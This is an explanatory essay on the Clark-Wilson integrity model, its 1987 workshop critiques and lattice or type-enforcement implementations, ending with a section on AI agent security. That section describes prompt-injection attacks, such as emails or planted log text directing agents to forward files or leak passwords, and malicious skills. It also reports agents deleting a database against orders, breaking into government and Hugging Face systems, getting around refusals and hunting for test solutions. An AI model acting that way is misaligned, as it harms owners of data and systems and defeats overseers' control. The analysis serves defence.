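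These checks can show that an entry is plausible, but not always that it is true. The storekeeper's false count of 100 parts would pass them because it matches the order. The assurance group raised a similar problem about data from other companies. It observed that Clark and Wilson had not included anything as basic as a signature, and that they seemed to assume a single authority certified everything, as in one large corporation. If the supplier sends its invoice electronically, the buyer's firm can treat it as a UDI and compare it with the order, but C5 gives the firm no way to prove who sent it.

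### Why E4 makes the scheme mandatory

Without E4, the invoice clerk could get around the other rules by adding a triple that gave him Order and Receive. Under E4, only people who can certify a program may change its list of permissions; using the program or owning the data is not enough. E4 also bars anyone who can certify a program from running it, so the person who certifies Pay cannot use it to pay himself. Ordinary users cannot switch these controls off, which makes them mandatory in Clark and Wilson's sense.

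IBM applied this strictly to its developers. A developer needed an exception from senior management to be enrolled as a user, and even then he could never run a program he had been responsible for. IBM also gave the job of maintaining the list of programs and data to someone who had none of a security officer's other duties. Murray thought that this separated duties further and kept the amount any one person needed to know manageable.

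E4 still leaves certifiers with much power. Clark and Wilson conceded that their system is less able than a military one to prevent misuse by the security officer. A certifier who cannot run Pay could still authorize a friend to run it.

### The cost of certification

Clark and Wilson described certification as complex and prone to error, and noted that people must repeat it after every program change. For example, suppose the supplier offers 2% off for prompt payment, and a programmer alters Pay so that it deducts $1,176 from Cash instead of $1,200. Payables still has to fall by the full $1,200, because the firm has settled the whole debt. The remaining $24 is a gain for the owners, so the program must add it to their stake. If the programmer forgets this step, the firm will have $5,024 in cash and stock but an owners' stake of only $5,000. The earlier certification of Pay can't rule out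 this error, because it covered only the old version.

Clark and Wilson responded mainly by trying to reduce the number of things people have to certify. They wanted future research to move as much of the work as possible from certification to enforcement. The granularity group agreed this was possible and identified two C rules that systems might eventually enforce. IBM's conflict matrix already did some of this by automatically blocking incompatible permissions.

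Another way to make certification easier is to write smaller programs. The granularity group thought that each TP should have one well-defined function, and that its purpose should be obvious to the manager who grants access to it. It argued that people can always gain enough confidence in a program that is simple enough. But splitting programs up produces more of them, and the assurance group had heard from the developers of LOCK, a secure computer that Honeywell was building, that even very simple applications produced large numbers of TPs and CDIs. The firm would then find the whole collection harder to understand, even though each program was easier to check.

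Some of the workshop's concern came from the word "certification", which had come to mean a particular formal procedure in the Orange Book. Clark and Wilson replied that they had meant any method acceptable in the circumstances. At IBM, for example, the developer, the owner and the maintainer of a transaction each had to certify that it met its specification before it went into use. This takes much less work than a mathematical proof, but the induction is then only as reliable as those three people's judgement.

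### Whether valid steps add up to a valid system

The assurance group, which included Clark, was most doubtful about combining the parts. It doubted whether any useful definition of a well-formed transaction would make a series of such transactions well formed too.

Part of the problem was that "valid" could mean two things. The person certifying a program may check only the data it uses, but the conclusion of the induction is that all the data is valid. Suppose the firm does not want its outstanding orders to exceed its $5,000 in cash. It has one program for ordering parts and another for ordering office supplies, and each checks that the orders in its own file total no more than $5,000. The firm could then order $3,000 of parts and $3,000 of office supplies. Each program would have done what its certifier expected, but the firm would have committed to spending $6,000.

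The induction is sound if "valid" means the same thing at every step. The firm could certify both ordering programs against the condition on total orders, and then no sequence of them would violate it. But each program would need access to both files, and each certifier would need to understand everything that affected the total. This is easy with two programs but may be impractical with hundreds, which seems to be the strongest part of the group's objection.

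A business could avoid the problem by choosing a condition that is easy to preserve, such as requiring the books to balance. The group accepted that this might work but thought the condition was too weak, since users could still corrupt the accounts in any way that left them balanced. If Pay sent the $1,200 to the wrong supplier, for instance, Cash and Payables would still fall by the same amount. The group asked Clark and Wilson to describe a large set of useful conditions that would still hold after a long series of transactions.

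The group also found circular dependencies. The system checks a user's identity against a file of passwords or similar records. That file is a CDI, so only a TP may change it, and the system must check the identity of whoever runs that TP against the same file. The group considered such circles fatal to the proof, because developers cannot prove either part correct without first proving the other.

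The group was also unsure whether anyone could draw a boundary around a real system that included everything its integrity depended on. A proof about the ledger is of little use if the program that displays it to the treasurer shows the wrong figures, so the display program needs certification too. Some important checks happen outside the computer, such as when a bank's auditors write to customers to ask whether their balances are right.

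In the summary that Donn Parker and Peter Neumann wrote for Katzke and Ruthberg, the group questioned whether the induction was sound "for any but toy systems". A member of the audience objected that a Boeing 747 can fly although nobody has formally verified it. The reply was that the 747 had gone through steps very similar to formal assurance and probably would not fly without them. The group wanted Clark and Wilson to write out a system, even a trivial one, in formal notation, prove that it preserved integrity, and have a computer check the proof.

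The IBM system, which Murray said followed all nine rules, was substantial, but it does not settle the question about induction. IBM relied on programming standards and sign-offs to establish that its transactions were valid, and Murray did not claim that anyone had proved that the system as a whole stayed valid.

Clark and Wilson did not provide the proof in their comments after the workshop. They acknowledged that some people expect a "model" to be more complete than theirs was. Someone had suggested calling it a "framework", because it mixed the functions of particular applications with the controls of the underlying system, and they thought this might be a better word. The concession is significant because a framework specifies what designers need to check and who should check it, but does not guarantee the result.

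The final session was harsher. According to Parker and Neumann, the organisers allowed only negative comments, and participants generally believed that the workshop had made only a bare beginning. They had agreed on little more than a common vocabulary. The format must have exaggerated the pessimism, but the request for a worked proof was fair, and nobody at the workshop met it.

### The IVP as a second check

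The induction needs the IVP only once, to confirm that the starting state is valid. Clark and Wilson pointed out that a system could skip even this check by starting with no data and using only TPs from then on, because an empty state contains nothing invalid.

Clark and Wilson had a more practical purpose for the IVP. One commenter had said that the only reason to have one was that they did not trust the rest of their method, and they agreed that this was true in practice. A business balances its books every year even if it has controlled every transaction. They described the IVP as another example of separation of duty, because someone who wanted to corrupt the data undetected would have to defeat two separate procedures.

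The assurance group doubted that IVPs and TPs were really separate. The people who write an IVP would probably work from the same specification as the people who write the TPs, and most errors in specifications are omissions. Suppose the designers forget that the firm sometimes returns faulty parts to the supplier. No TP will record returns, and the IVP will not check for them. If the firm sends back 10 parts, the Stock account will still show 100, and the IVP will not detect the error.

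This is a good objection to an IVP that only compares the records with one another. The objection is much weaker if somebody also counts the parts in the storeroom, because the count does not depend on the specification and will find 90. David Wilson, reporting for the workshop group on correspondence with reality, said that an IVP had two parts, one testing the internal consistency of the data and the other comparing the data with the real world. He and Clark later wrote that the IVP must do both to be a serious cross-check. They admitted that the external part was hard to include in a formal model, since it happens outside the computer.

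The nine rules also leave open what should happen when the IVP finds an error. C2 describes programs that start from a valid state, but after the count, the firm's data are in an invalid one. The group on correspondence with reality concluded that a system might need special TPs to correct errors. For the missing parts, such a program could take $120 off Stock and record that the supplier owes the firm $120. The audit group added that data become less trustworthy the longer they go unchecked. It suggested marking each CDI with the date of its last IVP and reporting any that were overdue.

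Checking a busy system is difficult because some transactions are always unfinished. A check on the night after the delivery would find $1,200 of parts with no invoice. The group on correspondence with reality recommended taking a snapshot, balancing everything that could be balanced, and listing the rest as items in suspense. The next snapshot should include the invoice, which would clear the item. An item that never cleared would need investigation.

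### Data with nothing to check against

The external check is possible because the Stock account describes parts that somebody can count. *Commercial Security* treats this correspondence as the basis of the whole model, since the information in a commercial system represents some aspect of the business that owns it. After the workshop, Clark and Wilson similarly wrote that one limit of the model was perhaps that it worked best where there was an external reality to compare with the data.

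Their examples of harder cases were weather and election forecasts. The firm would have the same difficulty with a forecast that it will need 100 more parts next month. The rules could ensure that only the production manager changed the forecast, that she used a certified program, and that the log recorded each change. An IVP could check that the monthly figures added up to the annual total. But nothing in the storeroom would show whether the forecast was right, and the firm would have to wait a month to find out. If it had ordered the parts by then, the check would come too late to prevent the mistake.

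## The case that military mechanisms can enforce commercial integrity

The nine rules do not specify what kind of computer should enforce them. In 1987 the obvious candidates were the machines that manufacturers had designed to meet the Orange Book's requirements, and several of their designers thought these machines could enforce the rules with modest additions. If they were right, businesses could use technology whose development the military had already paid for.

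The designers of military systems had good reasons to think their mechanisms could enforce commercial integrity. Labels can mark things other than secrets, and a machine that enforces the Bell-LaPadula rules can also enforce Biba's integrity rules. A payment program also cannot protect the accounts if somebody can bypass it and edit the disk directly, and the Orange Book's higher classes were meant to make that very difficult. Theodore Lee added that a system in those classes must protect its own core software from tampering, so the Orange Book had never been concerned only with disclosure.

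### Lipner's labels for jobs

Steven Lipner had already tried to use military labels in business in his 1982 paper, *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications*. He proposed that a category could stand for a kind of work instead of a kind of secret.

The table shows a simplified version that uses only secrecy categories and the Bell-LaPadula rules. Users can read a file only if they hold every category on it. They can write to a file only if the file has every category they hold. Running a program counts as reading it.

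| File and its categories | Production user (Live code, Live data) | Application developer (Development, Tools) | System programmer (System work, Tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business records (Live code, Live data) | read and write | none | none |
| Programs in use (Live code) | read only | none | none |
| Programs being written (Development, Tools) | none | read and write | none |
| System programs being changed (System work, Tools) | none | none | read and write |
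| Compilers and other tools (Tools) | none | read only | read only |
| System programs in use (no categories) | read only | read only | read only |

A payroll clerk, as a production user, can run the payroll program and change the payroll records. She cannot alter the program, because its file lacks the Live data category that she holds. The developer who wrote the program can neither change the copy in use nor run it on real records. The labels therefore enforce what Clark and Wilson later called the most basic separation rule.

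Somebody still has to move finished programs into use, which the labels forbid. Lipner gave this job to system controllers and exempted them from the rule against writing down.

Lipner's full scheme added Biba's integrity labels. According to Sandhu, it had two secrecy levels, three secrecy categories, three integrity levels and two integrity categories. That allows 2 × 2³ × 3 × 2² = 192 labels, of which Lipner used nine. System programs had the highest integrity. The audit trail had the highest secrecy, so every process could add to it but only system managers could read it. Writing up can let an unclassified process damage a secret file, but it is useful here because the system allows processes only to append.

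Lipner also needed two rules that the labels did not supply. Production users could run only production code, and nobody could be both an application programmer and a production user. Sandhu thought additions and exemptions of this kind appeared necessary for the application Lipner had in mind.

### What the labels could not express

Clark and Wilson acknowledged that Lipner's combination came closer to what they wanted, but said it still could not tie a data item to the particular programs allowed to change it. Lipner labelled programs and data separately. In the firm that buys parts, the buyer, storekeeper, invoice clerk and treasurer would all be production users; Order, Receive, Bill and Pay would be production code; and the accounts would be production data. The invoice clerk could therefore run all four programs and pay a company he had invented.

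Adding more categories does not solve this on its own. Suppose the Stock account is labeled with an integrity category called Inventory, so that only users who hold Inventory can write to the account. If the storekeeper holds it, he can change Stock with a text editor as easily as with Receive. If he does not, Receive cannot change Stock when he runs it, because a program runs with its user's label.

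The difficulty comes from how a lattice policy is defined. Under axioms by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, which Sandhu sets out, if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C. A well-formed transaction is designed to break this rule. What the storekeeper types may flow into Receive, and Receive's output into Stock, but what he types must never flow directly into Stock. Sandhu gives a similar example about secrecy, in which sensitive information may reach a less sensitive file only through a program that sanitizes it. He says that designers typically treat such cases as exceptions to the lattice.

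Clark and Wilson were objecting to these exceptions when they complained that Biba left all data entry to a security officer or trusted process. A defender of Biba could reply that a transformation procedure is a trusted process. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann made this point in their summary of the 1987 workshop, noting that the two terms share the initials TP. Clark and Wilson also equate the two in their paper.

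This reply answers part of the objection. Both models need a program that people have decided to trust. But Biba's model has no equivalent of rule E1, which ties each program to the data it may change. Once a process is trusted to raise the integrity of data, his model treats the Stock account and the payroll the same.

### Lee's partially trusted programs

In *Using Mandatory Integrity to Enforce "Commercial" Security*, which Katzke and Ruthberg reprinted in the workshop report, Lee tried to fill this gap while keeping labels. He used Biba's integrity categories but gave each running program two sets of them instead of one. The first, *v-min*, is the minimum label on the input the program may accept, and the second, *a-max*, is the maximum label on the data it may change. If *L*(*O*) is the set of categories on a file *O*, the rules for a program *S* are as follows.

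- *S* may write to *O* if *L*(*O*) ⊆ *a-max*(*S*).
- *S* may read *O* if *v-min*(*S*) ⊆ *L*(*O*) or *a-max*(*S*) ⊆ *L*(*O*).

For an ordinary program the two sets are the same, and the rules reduce to Biba's. If the sets differ, the program can read one kind of data and write another, but only the kinds its labels specify. Lee called such a program partially trusted.

Suppose the Stock and Unbilled accounts share the category Inventory. (The orders, deliveries and log would need similar treatment.) The firm gives Receive a *v-min* of {Storekeeper} and an *a-max* of {Inventory}. The storekeeper logs in with the label {Storekeeper}.

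1. The count he types carries the label {Storekeeper}, so Receive can read it.
2. The accounts carry the label {Inventory}, so Receive can change them.
3. His text editor has the label {Storekeeper} for both purposes, so it cannot change the accounts.
4. Anything the invoice clerk types carries the label {Invoice clerk}, so Receive will not accept it.

The labels on Receive now contain the same information as an access triple. The first set identifies the user by role and the second identifies the data.

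Much of the scheme depends on administrative procedures. Lee listed eight, including giving every role and every type of controlled data its own category and deciding which roles conflict. Programs in use carry a "production software" category that nobody can log in with, so no user can alter them directly. Security officers change permissions only through special programs, which Lee wanted to stop officers from changing their own permissions or authorizing a transaction they could run themselves. He also wanted to bar anyone from authorizing a transaction they were not competent to understand, but admitted that this rule was more subjective.

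The labels are also awkward in other ways. Taken literally, the second half of the reading rule lets a program read its accounts only if each one carries every category the program may write. If Stock and Unbilled had different categories, Receive could update both but read neither. Lee noted that a different formulation might be more satisfying. Any other software or data that Receive uses must also carry the Storekeeper category, so a software library shared by 40 roles would need 40 categories. Lee thought this made sense on reflection, because Receive is certified to work only with material from its own role. But a program that two roles needed would probably require two copies with different labels.

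William Shockley of Gemini Computers also argued that existing technology was enough, in *Implementing the Clark/Wilson Integrity Policy Using Current Technology*. Gemini made GEMSOS, an operating system that the workshop's assurance group described as combining a hierarchical integrity policy with "trust" and integrity categories. GEMSOS therefore had much the same elements as Lee's scheme.

### Type enforcement and LOCK

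Earl Boebert and Richard Kain had proposed a different solution in 1985, two years before Clark and Wilson's paper. *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies* replaced ordered levels with a table. In their method, now called type enforcement, each running program belongs to a domain, each data item has a type, and the table lists what each domain may do to each type. The table for part of the parts purchase could look like this:

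| Domain | Storekeeper's typed counts | Stock | Unbilled | Payables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storekeeper's ordinary programs | read and write | none | none | none |
| Receive | read only | read and write | read and write | none |
| Bill | none | none | read and write | read and write |

No domain or type ranks above another, so Denning's rule about indirect flows doesn't apply. The first two rows let the storekeeper's count reach Stock only through Receive. Engineers call such a route an assured pipeline. The table covers the program and data in an access triple, and the system needs a second list of which users may start a program in which domain. Ordinary users cannot change the table or the list, so the controls are mandatory.

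Honeywell was building type enforcement into LOCK, a computer with specially designed security hardware. The National Computer Security Center sponsored the project and wanted LOCK to exceed the requirements of the Orange Book's class A1. At the workshop, Boebert, Honeywell's chief scientist for this work, explained how LOCK could enforce Clark and Wilson's rules as well as the Orange Book's. Parker and Neumann were impressed by how readily it did so. They took this as a demonstration that one system could provide both integrity and confidentiality, with the integrity controls built as an extension of the core software that protected secrets.

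The demonstration was weaker evidence than a working accounting system would have been. LOCK was still in development, and the workshop's bibliography lists Boebert's presentation only as slides. But the design showed that type enforcement could represent the triples without much contrivance.

The assurance group went further and declared the enforcement of the E rules "a solved problem". It had looked at LOCK, GEMSOS, a version of Digital's VMS, IBM's RACF and two designs from Paul Karger and a British government laboratory. These ranged from paper designs to products on sale, and from the Orange Book's class C2 to beyond A1. Boebert wrote the group's report. Its members included Lee, Shockley and Lipner, so many of the people who judged the problem solved had proposed solutions to it, but Clark was also a member.

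The group meant only that systems could control who ran which program on which data. It remained very doubtful that anyone could show the programs kept the data valid. Lee's scheme has the same limit, because he labels a transaction only after somebody has certified it.

### The operating system and the application

According to Parker and Neumann, participants disagreed considerably before the workshop about how Clark and Wilson's model related to the Orange Book, but came to see the two as compatible. The Orange Book mainly covered the operating system, while the model mainly covered the application running on it.

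In this view, the application needs the operating system's protection. The granularity group gave the example of "superzapping", using a powerful utility to change data without going through the normal programs. If the invoice clerk could superzap the Payables account, it would not matter how carefully Bill checked his invoices. The assurance group observed that a weak operating system weakens even strong programs running on it. Parker and Neumann still thought businesses could gain a good deal by adopting parts of the model on their existing, imperfect systems, provided that nobody could compromise the operating system.

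The division is approximate. The Orange Book also requires some protection for the system's own integrity, and Wilson suggested that separation of duty could apply to people who configure an operating system. Still, a business might want both, because a system that protects itself perfectly could let the invoice clerk pay a company that does not exist.

### How much of the 1987 claim survived

Clark and Wilson's narrower claim was that the Bell-LaPadula lattice cannot directly ensure that data is changed only through well-formed transactions, or base separation of duty on those transactions. The constructions support this claim, since Lipner needed extra rules and an exemption, Lee needed programs with two labels, and Boebert and Kain gave up the ordering. Lee called his additions logical extensions of the Orange Book but conceded that they were not explicitly in it. Parker and Neumann also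 noted that the schemes of Lee, Shockley and Boebert went beyond what the Orange Book required.

The broad claim about military and commercial security, that there was "not an effective overlap between the mechanisms needed for the two", now looks too strong. The constructions reuse the Orange Book's user identification, its protection of the system against tampering and its principle that ordinary users cannot change the controls. Lee also reuses the labels. The Bell-LaPadula rules themselves cannot enforce commercial integrity, but the computers built to enforce those rules probably can, with some additions.

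The granularity group accepted that Lee had shown how to fit Clark and Wilson's model into Biba's, but found this "not particularly useful or enlightening". It thought a model should match its objective closely, so that users do not have to force the two together. The group suspected that Clark and Wilson's mechanisms could also enforce the military's policy, but only with a lot of unnecessary work.

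This seems right, because rule C3 leaves the final check of the settings to a person. A manager who reads the triple (storekeeper, Receive, {Stock, Unbilled}) can see what it allows. To learn the same thing from Lee's labels, the manager would have to compare several sets of categories, which a computer can do more easily than a person.

### The Chinese Wall

Two years later, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* brought the argument to a commercial policy about secrecy. The paper analysed a rule for financial firms that advise competing companies. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not see a rival's. In Britain, the Stock Exchange's requirements on this had the force of law.

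The policy groups each company's files into a dataset and puts the datasets of competing companies into one conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any dataset, but after that her permissions depend on what she has already read. If she opens Oil Company A's dataset, she may no longer open Oil Company B's. She may still open Bank A's, because a bank does not compete with an oil company. If she had started with Oil Company B, the system would have barred her from Oil Company A instead.

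A second rule covers writing. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and a colleague can read those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, the colleague will see information about two competitors. Brewer and Nash therefore allowed people to write to a company's files only if they could not read any other company's confidential information. Everyone could read information that the firm had disguised so that nobody could identify the company.

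The policy also affects staffing. If five car companies compete, the firm needs at least five analysts to cover them. Even five may not be enough, because if they all choose to work on Oil Company A, none of them may open Oil Company B's files.

Brewer and Nash tried to express the Chinese Wall policy in the Bell-LaPadula model by giving each company a category and each analyst a permitted combination of categories. With three conflict-of-interest classes of three companies each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations that include one company from each class. If an analyst falls ill and a manager wants to give her companies to a colleague, the labels don't record what the colleague has already read, so the manager cannot tell whether the change is safe. Assigning combinations in advance also removes the analyst's free choice. Giving everyone every category would restore that choice but remove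 the restriction on access to competing companies. Brewer and Nash concluded that Bell-LaPadula could model the free choice or the mandatory restriction, but not both.

Sandhu replied that a lattice could enforce the policy if designers distinguished the analyst from the programs that run for her. In his version, the analyst's clearance starts empty and grows as she chooses companies, but it can never include two competitors. Each session she opens has a fixed label. If she has read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, she can open a session for the oil company alone and write to its files, because that session cannot read the bank's. Brewer and Nash's writing rule would stop her from writing to either company's files.

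Sandhu's answer is convincing on information flow and gives a more practical rule for writing. But Brewer and Nash were right that fixed clearances are not enough. The system also needs a way to record the analyst's choices and decide how her clearance may grow, which the two Bell-LaPadula rules do not provide. As with Lee's scheme, a lattice could serve a commercial policy once it had an extra mechanism.

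Brewer and Nash also wanted their policy to work alongside rule E2, which they said many commercial systems followed. A firm might let an analyst use a spreadsheet program and open a company's files, but not use the spreadsheet on those files. An access triple can express this. But they warned that the wall must apply to the person. If it applied separately to each pairing of a person and a program, an analyst could open two competitors' files by using a different program for each.

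### What designers adopted

Clark and Wilson had suggested an "Orange Book for industry" with its own rating levels. For a higher rating, products such as RACF would need better ways to authenticate users and better rules about who could run which programs. They would also have to divide the security officer's job so that one person added users and another wrote their permissions. Clark and Wilson thought businesses would value these changes much more than an A or B rating from the existing Orange Book.

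The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST, intended to pursue the idea. In the workshop report, Stuart Katzke planned prototypes, a second workshop and then a draft national or federal standard, with tests to check whether products met it. He also reported that many people thought operating systems should provide basic capabilities that let each organisation enforce its own integrity policy, rather than build in any one policy.

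Ivan (1991) found in *A Comparison of Data Integrity Models* that integrity still had no accepted standard four years after Clark and Wilson's paper. No industry equivalent based on the nine rules seems to have followed. The Orange Book's successor, the Common Criteria, let customers and manufacturers write their own security requirements, which is closer to the view Katzke reported.

Parts of the model fared better. The workshop's audit group had wanted to replace "user" with "job function" in many of the rules, since people's access should depend on the work they do. David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of NIST developed this idea in 1992 as role-based access control, in which administrators give permissions to roles, such as storekeeper, and assign people to those roles. Role-based access control became an American national standard in 2004, with optional rules to stop one person from holding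 or using conflicting roles. These rules provide some separation of duty, but a role can still include plain permission to write to a file, so roles alone do not guarantee well-formed transactions.

Type enforcement spread through SELinux, a set of mandatory controls for the Linux operating system that the US National Security Agency released in 2000. SELinux assigns programs to domains and files to types, and it can allow only one program to change a particular file. Android phones also use it, so a mechanism from military research now protects ordinary commercial computers, often by limiting the damage if an attacker takes over a program. It does not ensure that the permitted program makes only valid changes.

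In 2006, Umesh Shankar, Trent Jaeger and Reiner Sailer tried to make that requirement practical with a relaxed model called CW-Lite. Clark and Wilson expected people to certify every transformation procedure in full, while CW-Lite concentrates on the places where a trusted program takes in untrusted data. The developer marks each of these inputs and supplies a filter that accepts or rejects the data, and a tool checks the SELinux settings for any other route by which untrusted data could reach the program. This automates much of the checking, but the tool does not prove that the filters are correct. For example, CW-Lite would not detect the error if Receive's filter accepted a count of 100 for an order of 90.

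## Whether the main danger of AI agents is a failure of integrity

Clark and Wilson's rules assume fixed programs. Receive does the same thing each time the storekeeper runs it, so people can examine it once and then rely on it. An AI agent chooses its next tool call after reading what the last one returned, and that call may send a message, move money or change a file. Some security researchers have concluded that agents mainly need integrity protection, much as Clark and Wilson concluded about business computing. How far they are right depends on how broadly "integrity" is defined.

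### Decisions based on untrustworthy observations

Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier made this case in 2025 in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published in Schneier on Security. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of decision-making that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed for fighter pilots. An agent goes through a similar loop when it reads the result of a tool call, interprets it, chooses the next call and makes it.

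Boyd's pilots could mostly rely on what they observed, because fooling a radar took stealth or jamming. An agent that browses the web reads text that anyone could have written. Raghavan and Schneier think prompt injection may be unsolvable in current language models, because a model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has no way to mark which parts carry authority. Attackers can copy any special marks that developers put around untrusted text, and they can also attack a second model added to check the first.

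The other steps have weaknesses too. Someone who poisons the training data can affect how a model interprets text long before anyone uses the model. Training can also reward the wrong decisions, and a tool's description may not match what the tool does. An agent's memory makes these problems worse, because a planted instruction can stay in the conversation history and may even be carried into a summary of it.

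Raghavan and Schneier therefore want new systems to protect the integrity of an agent's input, processing and output. Suppose an agent that handles a firm's email receives a message giving a supplier's new bank account number. Input integrity would require evidence that the supplier sent the message. Processing integrity would require the agent to treat the number as a claim to check, even if the message includes an order to change the record. Output integrity would require the agent to put the right number in the right supplier's record. Clark and Wilson's rule C5 similarly requires a program to respond to any input with a valid action or none.

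Schneier returned to the subject at a security conference in March 2026. According to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), he gave double-entry bookkeeping as a familiar example of a process with integrity and said that "when computers have write access to the world, correctness is paramount."

The point about inputs is convincing. An agent that cannot tell who is giving it orders will not reliably protect a firm's secrets or its records. But integrity has become a very broad idea here. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 disabled Windows machines around the world without any attacker. At the conference, Schneier called it an integrity failure, though it harmed airlines by making their computers unusable. If integrity means that a system works correctly, almost every security failure is a failure of integrity, and the claim that integrity is the main problem is true but not very informative.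 Robert Courtney warned in 1987 that the word meant little until people decided what it required in a particular setting.

### Four properties an agent should have

In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what integrity requires of an agent by comparing agents to compilers, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the machine then does what the code prescribes. An agent translates a request in ordinary language into tool calls, and it should be correct in the same sense if those calls do what the user intended.

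They trace attacks on agents to two sources, untrusted data and untrusted tools, and define four properties to deal with them.

- Instruction integrity: every action must result from an instruction by an authenticated user. An agent violates this if a user asks it to summarise an email and it obeys a sentence in the email that tells it to forward all files to a stranger. The user may delegate some authority, for example by telling the agent to follow a recipe on a web page.
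- Data-flow integrity: data may go only where their origin permits. Suppose a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. Text planted in a log file makes the agent add private settings, which may include passwords, to the report.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant material in what the agent reads must not sway its decisions. An agent violates this if it gives a research paper a better review because the paper describes itself as the best work in its field.
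- Tool integrity: a tool must do what its documentation says and have no hidden effects. A tool for generating images violates this if it also reads the user's login key and sends it to a remote server.

The image tool is a Trojan horse of the same kind as Harry's text editor.

Judgment integrity is the only one of the four that Qu and colleagues express as a formula:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

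Here *q* is the user's request, *d* is the untrusted data the agent must read, and *J* is the agent's decision. *δ* is any addition to the data that is irrelevant to the task, and ⊕ means inserting that addition into the data. For example, if an agent would give a paper 6 out of 10, adding a sentence of self-praise to the paper should not change the score.

The formula is harder to apply than it looks because an addition counts as irrelevant if it would not change a correct reasoner's answer. Testers therefore have to know the correct answer, or at least agree on what should affect it. Self-praise in a paper is easy to classify, but a previous buyer's comment in a shop's product listing could be useful evidence or a planted advertisement.

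The formula also requires consistency but not accuracy, since an agent that gave every paper a 6 would satisfy it. In words, Qu and colleagues also require that the agent's decisions derive from objectives aligned with the user's. Unlike the formula, this wording would rule out an agent that pursued the wrong goal even when nobody had tampered with anything.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties, if they all hold, leave an attacker no route. At each step an agent is reasoning, constructing a tool call or executing one. Corrupting the reasoning violates judgment integrity. Corrupting the construction of the call violates instruction integrity if the agent chooses the wrong tool, and data-flow integrity if it fills in the wrong data. Corrupting the execution violates tool integrity.

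This is a good argument about attackers, but its standard of correctness is the user's intention, which was not Clark and Wilson's standard. Suppose the invoice clerk tells an agent to pay a company he has invented, and the agent does so. The instruction came from an authenticated user, the data went where he wanted, nobody biased the agent's judgment and every tool worked as documented, but the firm still lost its money. Separation of duty exists because the person giving the instruction may be the threat, and none of the four properties replaces it.

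### Which defences cover which property

Qu and colleagues then assessed 11 defences by examining how they work, without running attacks against them. In the table, "full" means that a defence provably enforces the property, and "partial" means that it has a relevant mechanism but an attacker could get past it.

| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | partial | partial | partial | none |
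| TaskShield | partial | partial | none | none |
| Progent | partial | guaranteed where its rules apply | none | none |
| CaMeL | full | full | none | none |
| NemoClaw | none | none | none | partial |
| SafeClaw-R | partial | none | none | partial |
| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | partial | partial | partial | partial |

PromptArmor and PIA-Detection use a language model to find injected instructions before the agent acts on them, but they may miss some, particularly if the attacker adapts to the detector. TaskShield has a model check each tool call against the user's goal, and attackers can try to fool that model too. Progent enforces written rules about which calls the agent may make. CaMeL plans the tool calls from the user's request before any untrusted text can influence them, then tracks where data go. It is the only system with full marks on any criterion. An eleventh system, DRIFT,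 also plans the calls in advance but relies partly on a model to judge whether the agent has departed from the plan.

The systems in the last three rows protect OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework whose users install "skills" (add-on tools) written by other people. NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, but a malicious skill can still misuse whatever the sandbox allows. SafeClaw-R checks actions before the agent carries them out, and the other three combine several partial measures.

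The two groups of defences leave different gaps. Those in the first four rows do not guard against malicious tools, so the agent may correctly choose a tool that then steals a password. A sandbox confines the tool but does not stop the agent from using it for the wrong reason. Nothing in the table fully protects the agent's judgment, which Qu and colleagues consider the hardest property to enforce. A system can prevent untrusted text from influencing which tool the agent chooses, but an agent reviewing a paper has to read it, so the paper's text can still distort the review.

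### What went wrong in 2025 and 2026

Of the two best-known cases of 2025, the first was a failure of confidentiality and the second a failure of integrity. In June, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. The firm showed that an email from an outsider could make Copilot leak private data. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said it had affected no customers. In July, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, which involved no attacker, and called it unacceptable.

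In early 2026, attackers planted more than 1,000 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public skill library to collect users' passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, according to Qu and colleagues. The attackers, whose campaign was called ClawHavoc, disguised the skills as ordinary tools for trading and office work.

Most of the other prominent cases of 2026 had no outside attacker. In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI told the government that the agent had then read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records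 or deleted data. Australia's defence minister said the site held only aggregated figures, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still considered the breach unacceptable and complained that the agent had found a way around refusals.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was larger. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability searched its servers for solutions to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that agents had run code on dozens of servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. A Hugging Face employee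 told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Anthropic then reviewed its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations. PBS reported that the earliest case dated from April and that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The models were working on a fictional hacking exercise and, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, mistakenly assumed that the real systems were part of it.

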